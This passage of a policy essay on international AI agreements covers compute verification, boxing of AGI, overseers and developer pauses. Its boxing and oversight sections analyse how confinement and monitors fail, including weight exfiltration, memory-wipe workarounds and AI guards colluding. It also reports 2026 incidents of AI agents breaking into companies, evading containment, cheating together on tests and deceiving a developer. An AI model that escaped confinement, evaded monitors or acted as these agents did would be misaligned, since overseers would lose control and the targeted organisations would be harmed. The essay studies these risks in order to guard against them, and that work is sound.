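The parties must notice a violation, agree that it is one and stop it before it does serious harm. A violator with 5,000 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, only one day more than the MIRI draft gives a government to explain itself. A data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in seven hours. Inspectors at large sites therefore need to spot signs of preparation, such as missing chips or new network cables, because the run may be over before anyone responds.

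A low limit gives the parties more time to respond to a violation, since dozens of existing models exceed it without disaster. Suppose the real danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, where Aguirre's proposal sets its absolute limit. A secret site with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach that level. If inspectors found the site after 100 days, the parties would have about six months to stop it. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, after three years the site could train an equally capable model in less than eleven days. Research restrictions therefore protect both the limit and the time to respond.

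Governments also need time to prepare the inspections. Scher and Thiergart thought a government that prioritized verification could have basic versions of many methods within months and more robust ones within a few years. If governments wait for a catastrophe before starting, they may have to choose between letting foreign inspectors read their most sensitive code and signing an agreement they can't check.

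### Large violations and small ones

It is much more plausible that governments could detect large violations than that they could detect all of them. A site with 100,000 chips needs a huge amount of electricity, a large building and hardware that only a few factories make. With tracking and inspections, governments would have a good chance of finding it, even if the owner tried to hide it. Nobody has shown that they could find every site with 1,000 chips, let alone every group of eight.

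Researchers who study verification acknowledge that it has unsolved problems. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions. Scher and Thiergart have no reliable answer to training spread over many small sites, and they doubt that their methods would work if a superintelligent system helped someone cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

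An agreement can tolerate some undetected cheating as long as the cheaters can't build agent AGI. Sixteen chips that need five years to train a model like those companies already sell pose little threat. A hidden network of twenty sites with 5,000 chips each is a serious threat, and a much smaller network could become just as serious if algorithms kept improving. The premise that parties can see violations in time is therefore most likely to hold early in an agreement, provided they find most of the existing chips and slow research on algorithms.

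## Boxing: confining an AI system

If governments fail to prevent agent AGI, developers could still agree to run it only under outside constraints. One of these is boxing, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few channels that people control. The idea draws on computer security, where engineers try to isolate a program so that it cannot communicate without permission. Sotala and Yampolskiy review several ways of applying it to AGI.

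### How boxing differs from other safeguards

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. Boxing would restrict the agent to sending orders to one pharmacy, with no other connections. Alignment would make it want to order what the patients need. With oversight, a pharmacist would read the orders and could switch the agent off. The hospital could also choose a less able system, such as one that has the price list but knows no chemistry. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists a similar approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "stunting", where an AI is run on inferior hardware or data.

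One of these safeguards can fail while the others hold. For example, a box should hold even if the agent inside is very capable and has terrible goals. But a useful box always has some opening, and somebody has to decide what can pass through, so boxing usually needs some oversight too.

### Four ways to confine a system

Yampolskiy would restrict what people ask the AGI. He ranks levels of communication from unrestricted to none, and favours a middle level where people ask only "safe questions", meaning ones they could eventually answer without the AGI. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to test first. This keeps people from acting on plans they can't judge, and a bad answer only leads the researcher to test the weaker treatment first. This approach assumes that people can recognise safe questions and will still do the testing themselves. The question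 about treatments would no longer be safe if a hospital skipped the trial because the AGI was usually right.

Another proposal is to put the AGI in a simulated world, watch what it does there and release it only if it behaves well. People could then find out that a system is dangerous before it does any real damage. This assumes that the AGI's behaviour in the simulation predicts its behaviour outside, but an AGI that realises it is in a simulation might behave well only until its release. The philosopher David Chalmers adds that people have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, which lets some information out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered nesting simulations, so that a system that escaped from one would still be in another, but did not find the idea very promising.

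Operators could also wipe the AGI's memory after each job, to stop it from pursuing long plans or learning about the people who confine it. This works only if the AGI can't leave notes for its later self and people remain willing to reset it. I. J. Good, an early writer on superhuman machines, warned that such a machine might manipulate people into leaving it alone. People may also come to depend on the AGI. For example, a company would hesitate to wipe its memory if only the AGI understood the company's accounts.

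The last group of methods, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call checks and balances, is meant to catch deception early. Operators can mix in test questions whose answers they already know, leave tempting resources in places the system is forbidden to enter, or give several different AGIs the same problem and compare their answers. Suppose one question in ten is a test, and the system lies in 20 of its answers. If it can't tell which questions are tests, the chance that at least one lie falls on a test is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it can tell, it will lie only on the other questions, and the tests will never catch it. Comparing answers works only if the AGIs don't all make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

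Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend confinement cautiously, as a first line of defence. A team that created an AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, so they suggest developing confinement software that is cheap and easy to install. They worry that a team might install it and think it had done enough. Confinement is also much less reliable when developers add it to a system they didn't design to be confined.

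### What a box costs

A perfectly sealed box would be useless, because nobody could observe the system inside. Every opening that lets something useful out could also let something harmful out, and the size of the opening matters more for some dangers than for others.

A narrow channel is good protection against a system that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Copying a model whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 93 days over a connection that carries a million bits a second, but just over two hours over one that carries a billion. A narrow channel does little to prevent manipulation, however, because a persuasive paragraph contains only a few thousand bits. Operators could make the AGI less able to manipulate people by keeping it from learning anything about them, but it could then do far fewer jobs.

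A system that can answer only yes or no can still be useful, because each answer can halve a list of possibilities, as in the earlier search for the temperature at which a glue fails. A drug company could find the most promising of a million candidate compounds with 20 questions. A malicious system could steer the company to a harmful compound just as quickly. The company is fairly safe if it tests the compound properly before giving it to anyone, but then the tests protect it as much as the box does.

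If a boxed system writes software for people to run, its programs leave the box, and each has whatever access its users give it. The company running the system could have programmers read every program first, but if the system writes 100,000 lines a day and a programmer can check 200 lines an hour, this would take about 63 programmers working eight-hour days. The company could also run each program in its own box for a while, but some programs eventually need outside access to do their jobs, as a payroll program does to pay people.

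A system that operates a company's computers needs even more access. It has to read messages, change records and pay suppliers to do its job. The company can still limit which files it opens and how much it spends. If the system can make at most 50 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, it can't directly spend more than $50,000 a day. But that limit doesn't restrict what it might persuade employees to do by email. To confine it as tightly as the system that answers yes or no, the company would have to give the work back to people.

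### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The new argument is a proof by contradiction:

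1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

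For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify the new program, Harm would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

The proof is valid, but it applies only to a test that is right about every possible program. A real safeguard can instead block every program that it can't show to be safe. It would block many harmless programs, but it could avoid letting a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because their definition also requires the control strategy to let the system act when there is no reason to predict harm.

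Time limits also help. If operators stop every program after an hour, they need to know only what it does in that hour, not whether it would ever finish. In principle, they can find out by running it in isolation first.

The proof relies on a kind of box. Step 2 requires that running T not harm anyone by itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. If a box also isolates the new program, the program's harmful last step has no effect, whether or not T finishes. Whether a particular box isolates a program depends on the box's design, which the theorem doesn't address.

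Alfonseca and colleagues reply to part of this. Engineers can prove that some programs are safe, such as those that schedule trains, but only by severely restricting the programs and their inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence under such restrictions would be no help with epidemics or poverty. That may well be true, but it is an argument about usefulness rather than computability. They also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that these won't cause a catastrophe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

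The theorem means that inspectors enforcing an agreement could never have a tool that correctly approves or rejects every program an AGI writes. They could instead require the AGI to write programs in a form that their tools can check, but the developer would have to give up whatever the AGI can't write in that form.

### The incidents of 2026

No AGI has yet tested a box, but less capable models have. These are among the incidents in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026):

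- In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies.
- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics, without reaching any personal information.
- In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.
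- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations.
- On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company.

There have probably been many more. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

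One reading is that the developers were careless and that better engineering would have prevented most of the harm. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their break-ins to tests that somebody had set up wrongly and left connected to the internet. Meta says that its model didn't escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to notice that its agents were cheating together on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). OpenAI has conceded that early warning signs could have led it to respond sooner. California alleges that the company kept testing stronger models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

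The other reading is that boxes fail against capable agents however hard people try. OpenAI's agents, unlike the other companies' models, worked around restrictions meant to contain them. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths, and that a capable and persistent agent may find one. The agent needs only one path that the box's builders failed to close. Persistence was also a problem when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 last summer. The model tried to deceive a real software developer, and Anthropic found it very hard to turn it away from this, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. None of these models was a superintelligence, which would presumably be better at finding paths.

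Most of the listed break-ins support the first reading, but they are not independent evidence. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies, and it linked Meta's incident to a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for the second reading, because it shows that an existing system can get past restrictions its developer was relying on. It doesn't show that the agents would have defeated a well-built box that someone was monitoring.

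Even a very low failure rate might be too high for an AGI if a single escape could be irreversible. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. A developer with that failure rate would be unlikely to get through 141,000 runs without a failure.

### The least careful developer

Agreement matters because one developer's box does not protect anyone from another developer's system. Suppose five companies each run an agent AGI. Four are careful, each with a 1% chance of an escape per year, and the fifth has a 30% chance. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.7, or about 33%. If the four careful companies made their boxes perfect, the chance would fall only to 30%. If the fifth company became as careful as the others, it would fall to about 5%. So the careful companies would reduce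 the risk much more by helping the fifth improve its box than by improving their own.

Open weights make boxing harder, because a developer can't box the copies that other people download. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, boxing a new closed model will contain similar abilities for only about that long. Stolen weights cause the same problem, and a thief will probably be less careful with them than the developer.

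Companies also profit from opening their boxes. Suppose a tightly confined agent earns a company $10 million a year. With full access to the company's systems and the internet, it would earn $30 million, but with a 1% yearly chance of an incident that costs the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. After subtracting its own expected loss of $5 million, the company would still expect to make $25 million a year, so it opens the box. Other people would lose an average of $50 million a year, and they may not have had a say. A rule that made the company pay for all the damage would change its decision, if it could afford to pay.

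People might also free a confined AGI for reasons other than money. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Miller's point that someone dying or losing a war might rationally free a dangerous AGI if doing so offered even a small chance of survival. They add that some designers might free an AGI because they believe advanced minds deserve freedom. A shared standard would have to hold in a crisis, when the people in charge of the box would have the strongest reasons to open it.

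### What a shared standard would have to require

A shared standard would first have to specify which systems need a box, and from what point in their development. Boxing only finished models would be too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development.

For the box itself, governments could build on *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, limit its permissions, and give it only temporary credentials that they can quickly revoke. It also advises them to rehearse emergency shutdowns and not to rely solely on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. The AI Security Institute made similar changes after its own incident, before which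 it had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing by October.

An agreement would also have to require independent experts to try to break each box before a dangerous system went into it. Developers would have to protect the weights of any system that needs a box, and never publish them. They would also have to report failures quickly, so that others could look for the same weakness. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the June breach, which became public more than three months later.

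The standard would also have to cover systems in everyday use, which the Australian guidance leaves out. A company can confine a test model tightly because it has no customers. Once the model is doing paid work, every new permission makes it more useful, so the standard would need to limit a deployed agent's access and specify who can approve more.

Inspectors would find these rules harder to check than a limit on compute. A forbidden training run needs thousands of chips for days or weeks, but an operator can open a box in seconds by changing a setting, with no visible change in electricity use. Occasional visits would therefore be of little use, and inspectors would need to stay at the site or install equipment that records everything entering and leaving it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access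 to its internal models and systems, but a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably also withdraw it.

No international body can yet impose such a standard. The AI Security Institute wants to develop technical practices that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't trying to make them compulsory. It belongs to an international network that published its first guidance on testing AI in July 2026. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so a strict standard adopted by every member would still not bind DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer.

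## Overseers strong enough to stop an AI system

An overseer is a person, an institution or another AI system that watches an AI system or its developer and has the power to stop it. A boxed system needs an overseer to decide what may leave the box, notice when the box fails and switch the system off. Overseers matter more as developers loosen the box, because little else restrains a system with wide access to a company's computers.

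### Kinds of overseer

Some overseers watch AI systems, like a pharmacist who reads a hospital agent's orders before they go out. Others watch developers, like an inspector who counts a company's chips or an outside evaluator the company lets into its offices. AI systems could do either job. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI inspectors could enforce treaties. A country might let such an inspector see all its secrets if the inspector could report only violations.

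Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term "AGI enforcement" for proposals in which AGIs watch other AGIs. In Armstrong's version, people check an AGI just above their own level, which checks one just above its level, and so on up to a superintelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would stop any member that misbehaved.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) also proposed a single guardian for the whole planet. The Nanny would be about as far above people as people are above apes, which he considers only mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, prevent dangerous technologies and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the Nanny as a way to delay dramatically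 superhuman AI until people understand how to create it well, or to prevent it forever.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, either people or machines could run the agency. Bostrom later argued that technology might put civilisation at high risk of destroying itself unless governments became much better at policing individuals and at governing the world together. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is heading that way and warns against relying too much on governance.

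The last proposal is an international agency that could halt AI projects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs above a compute threshold anywhere in the world.

| Proposal | Who oversees | What they watch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI enforcement | AI systems | Other AI systems |
| AI Nanny | One AI system | Everyone, including developers and their AI systems |
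| Singleton with global policing | People, AI systems or both | Everyone |
| Agency that can halt projects | People, perhaps with AI inspectors | Developers |

### Why an overseer has to be strong

The argument that weak overseers will fail runs roughly as follows:

1. An overseer must understand a system well enough to recognise danger, and act fast enough to stop it.
2. A system much more capable than its overseer may be too hard to understand and too fast to stop.
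3. So either people keep AI close to their own level, or the overseer must itself be an advanced AI.

Speed already makes some narrow systems hard to oversee. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the American stock market that rapid automated trading contributed to. If a system takes ten actions a second and a person needs a minute to judge each one, the system will have taken 600 actions before the person has judged the first. The person could make the system wait for approval, but its owner would then lose much of the benefit of its speed. Waiting also doesn't help if the overseer couldn't understand a plan even after studying it for a year.

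Greater capability can also make a system better at hiding what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned overall than the company's previous model but harder to monitor, mainly in tests that push it to evade monitoring.

The strength argument applies much less to overseers of developers. An agency that halts large training runs has to find chips and buildings and give orders to people, and it can do this without understanding a superintelligence. The agency loses this advantage if a developer already has an advanced AI that can help the developer hide or resist. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system.

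### Keeping AI within reach of its overseers

People could try to limit how far AI's abilities exceed their own. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are in every field, according to the broadcaster VOA. Few people would disagree about a gap that large, but nobody has a good measure of how large a gap an overseer could manage.

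An AI system can match people on average and still be far ahead of them in one field. Overseers have little to worry about if that field is chess, but they may be unable to stop a system that far exceeds them at persuasion or breaking into computers, even if it is worse than they are at running a hospital. A useful limit would therefore have to cover the abilities that help a system do harm or hide it. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, the limit would also have to be well below the level that seems dangerous.

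The number and speed of AI systems also affect whether people can oversee them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AGI that is no smarter than a good employee but works ten times as fast. Together they do the work of 10,000 people. If the company has 100 reviewers, each able to check the work of 20 people, they can check only a fifth of it. The company would have to run fewer copies, slow them down or leave most of their work unchecked.

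The gap would also shrink if people became more capable. Sotala and Yampolskiy review proposals to connect brains to computers or to copy human minds into software. Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, thought this would let people keep pace with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades. Nobody knows whether the technology for copying minds would arrive before AGI, so an agreement made now could hardly rely on it.

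Keeping AI weak enough for human overseers to stop would give up most of what superhuman AI could do, including any scientific work that people could not follow. It also makes the argument for outside control much more like the argument for prevention, because the parties would still have to agree not to build superintelligence, and they would need limits on training and inspectors to enforce them.

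### Who guards the guard

If people want the benefits of systems far more capable than they are, the overseer must be an advanced AI too. But an AI strong enough to stop a superintelligence is itself dangerous if its goals are wrong, so it also needs oversight. If its developers know how to make the overseer trustworthy, they could presumably make the original system trustworthy in the same way and do without the overseer. If they don't know how, adding an overseer leaves them with two dangerous systems.

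Armstrong's chain is meant to break the problem into small steps. But suppose it has ten steps, and at each one the overseer has a 95% chance of judging the next system correctly, given that the earlier judgements were right. The chance that every judgement is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise it above 95%, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Armstrong acknowledges that a system might misjudge a smarter one or that communication along the chain might fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the bottom of the chain must also be trustworthy, which may be no easier to achieve than a trustworthy superintelligence.

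If AGIs of similar ability oversee each other, none has to judge a smarter mind, at least until one becomes more capable than the rest. Suppose five AGIs watch a sixth, and each has an 80% chance of reporting it if it misbehaves. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail to report it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all stay silent, that chance rises to about 5%, and adding more AGIs of the same kind barely reduces it. Shared flaws are quite likely if developers build the overseeing AGIs with the same methods or run copies of one model.

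The guards might also side with the system they are watching. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the greatest challenge for AGI enforcement is ensuring that most of the AGIs are safe and don't unite against people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated even though the company had meant to isolate them from each other. This is some evidence that AI systems can work together when their developers don't want them to, but these agents were not guards, and nobody had trained them to report each other. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that enforcement by AGIs needs guards whose goals are compatible with human ones, which makes it a version of alignment rather than an alternative to it.

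A similar objection applies to the AI Nanny. According to the wiki page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building "Friendly AI", a superintelligence with reliably good goals. Goertzel finds it implausible that a Nanny would be as hard to build. A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, whereas his Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly becoming more intelligent. This is a fair point about relative difficulty, but it doesn't show that anyone could specify the Nanny's goals precisely enough, which Goertzel calls a tough problem with no perfect solution. He would tell the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misread its goals, but admits that it could misread that instruction too.

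Goertzel also argues that the Nanny wouldn't seek power for its own sake, because Omohundro's argument about power-seeking applies mainly to AI systems competing with rivals of similar strength. I don't find this convincing, because an agent's reason to stay switched on doesn't depend on having rivals. The Nanny could pursue its goals only while it was running, and it would have an explicit order to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to achieve them.

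Another objection is that the Nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, who could hardly build anything without that person noticing. If that comparison is right, people would be no better at supervising the Nanny than chimpanzees are at supervising people.

### When checking is easier than doing

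The regress stops if the guard can be much weaker or narrower than the system it oversees. A smoke alarm only detects smoke and can't make plans, so nobody needs a second device to guard against it. A guard this simple can be enough when checking a piece of work is much easier than doing it.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 would have to try 24 primes, working up from 2, to find 89 × 97, but could check that answer with one multiplication. With much larger numbers, an AI system might find factors that no person could, and an ordinary computer could still check them. An accounting program can likewise reject every payment above $1,000 without evaluating an agent's reasons for making it.

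Suppose a government asks an AGI for a twenty-year plan for the economy. To judge the plan, officials would have to predict how millions of people and companies would respond to it, which is most of the work of writing such a plan themselves. The officials could wait to see whether it succeeds, but that would take twenty years. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an example closer to AI safety, checking whether a change to an AGI's code preserves its goal of respecting human values. They think this is much harder than checking the security of a communications protocol and may be impossible.

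Even a formal proof can be misleading. Attackers have defeated particular implementations of cryptographic protocols that had been proved secure, because the proofs assumed something that wasn't true of the protocols in use. Sotala and Yampolskiy still recommend attempting formal proofs, which they consider the only way to become highly confident that a system is safe.

A weak overseer can block whatever it can't check, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, one of which is dangerous. Its overseer catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, so it will stop about 10,000 harmless actions a day. If a person needs five minutes to review each, the company running the system must employ about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days, and nearly everything they look at will be harmless. After a few weeks, the reviewers may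 start approving actions without reading them, or the company may stop using the overseer.

Narrow overseers are good at enforcing limits, such as how much money a system may spend or how many chips a developer may use. They are much less useful for deciding whether an AGI's advice is good. An agreement that relied on them would have to restrict AGIs to jobs whose results people can check, which would exclude much of the most valuable work.

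### The authority to stop

An overseer also needs permission to act and a duty to do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates the need for a duty with an accident at a Massachusetts railway station. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The danger was obvious and everyone there had the authority to stop the machine, but nobody had a specific duty to do so.

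With AI, the authority to order a stop is often missing. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when a system may start again. He also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of them. The missing means were mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems. The classification is only as reliable as the models' judgement, but the difference makes sense, because a court order can't stop an agent if nobody knows how to switch it off.

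A government can act quickly when a company obeys it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. It added a new safeguard and restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

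This shows that a government can halt a frontier model when the company runs it on its own servers and complies. It is no evidence that anyone could stop a system that resisted, or one with open weights. The order also affected far more people than it targeted, and outsiders had little basis for judging whether it was justified. An international agency that acted this way would soon be accused of helping one country's companies against another's.

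### An overseer that could dominate everyone

An agency able to stop every AI project in the world would need the power to stop those of the strongest governments. Whoever controlled it could forbid rivals to build advanced AI while building it themselves. Bostrom describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, and such an overseer would already have much of that power.

From the start, the AI Nanny would be strong enough to stop an AI system. Goertzel accepts that installing one would require either one party to impose it without asking or the great powers to cooperate more than they do today. If one party imposed it, the Nanny would serve whatever goals that party chose. If the great powers could agree to hand the world's surveillance systems and robots to a machine, they could probably also agree to limit training, which is a much smaller concession. Goertzel thinks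 nobody can practically halt technological progress, but it is hard to see why governments that couldn't agree to a halt would agree to a Nanny.

The usual protection against a powerful institution is to divide its powers. Suppose three bodies vote independently on whether to halt an AI system. Each has a 90% chance of voting for a halt in time in a real emergency, and a 10% chance of voting for one for its own advantage. The table shows how the chances of a timely halt and a self-serving halt depend on how many bodies must agree.

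| Who must agree | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of an abusive halt |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen body | 90% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three bodies to agree is better in both respects than relying on one, as long as two can act in time, which they may not. If the bodies need 6, 24 and 72 hours to decide, one could order a halt after 6 hours, but a second body's agreement would come after 24 hours and the third's after 72. Only the six-hour decision would come before a very large data centre could break the MIRI draft's training limit. The bodies would also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange when two countries hold most of the power.

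The overseer could act quickly without having lasting power if one official could order a short halt and several bodies had to approve a longer one. The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency limits work this way. A mistaken halt would then do limited harm, though thirty days could still be enough to ruin a small company or let a rival catch up. To keep the temporary power from becoming permanent, the rules would have to forbid the official from renewing the halt on the same evidence.

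An overseer with a narrow mandate might be able to halt training runs above a fixed size, for example, but not read private messages, choose which company builds a permitted model or build AI itself. Inspectors and courts could tell fairly easily whether it had exceeded its mandate. But it would have to ask for new powers whenever the danger took a form the treaty didn't mention, and algorithms would keep improving while the parties negotiated.

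An overseer whose powers expire has to justify itself again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a fixed term that ends with a vote on renewal. The end date is clear, and other treaties have used the same device. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and companies would know when to lobby. An overseer might also hesitate to start a long investigation shortly before its powers ran out. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

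All these safeguards work only if someone else can enforce them on the overseer. Governments can cut an agency's funding, ignore its orders or dismiss its staff. The Nanny would also have an end date, but after 200 years of controlling the world's robots, it would step down only if that were still its goal. An overseer that can overpower a superintelligence is probably too strong for anyone to remove. An agency can be much weaker if it starts early enough to halt training runs before they produce a superintelligence.

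## What developers have agreed among themselves

The companies that build frontier models could agree to hold back without waiting for a treaty. Since September 2026 several of their leaders have said that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some of their work. These steps count as coordination only if each company's restraint depends on the others'.

An agreement that could slow everyone down would have five features. It would set a threshold at which companies must stop and a common way to measure it. Outsiders would check that companies complied, and companies that broke the agreement would face consequences. It would also cover every frontier developer, because one that stayed out could overtake the rest.

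### Letters, pledges and pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gave no test for whether one system was more powerful than another, and no frontier developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, but they made no such agreement.

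Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June it had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse.

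The objection to requiring unanimity is fair. If six rivals each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the pledge depended only on the two closest rivals, the chance would be 64%. A conditional pledge among the leaders would be more likely to take effect, but it would leave more developers free to catch up.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as one of the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. The employees couldn't commit their employers to anything, but frontier companies depend on a small pool of skilled people, so they have some reason to listen.

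The first pauses followed that summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in part of its reinforcement learning, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another escape, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi lists among that month's new models in *AI #195*. Each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

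### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

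Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits only Altman of the three with a matching promise.

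Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could see things that someone testing only the finished model would miss. Suppose a company promises to check a model for deception every week during training but skips three weeks to meet a deadline. The finished model might pass its final test, but an evaluator with access to the training records could notice the gap.

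Evaluators could also help rivals detect cheating sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, for example by confirming to Anthropic that OpenAI had stopped a training run. The companies would have to let evaluators share that information with rivals, and so far they have been reluctant to give even the evaluators access. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would verify practices and report incidents but could not stop a training run.

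### The White House accord

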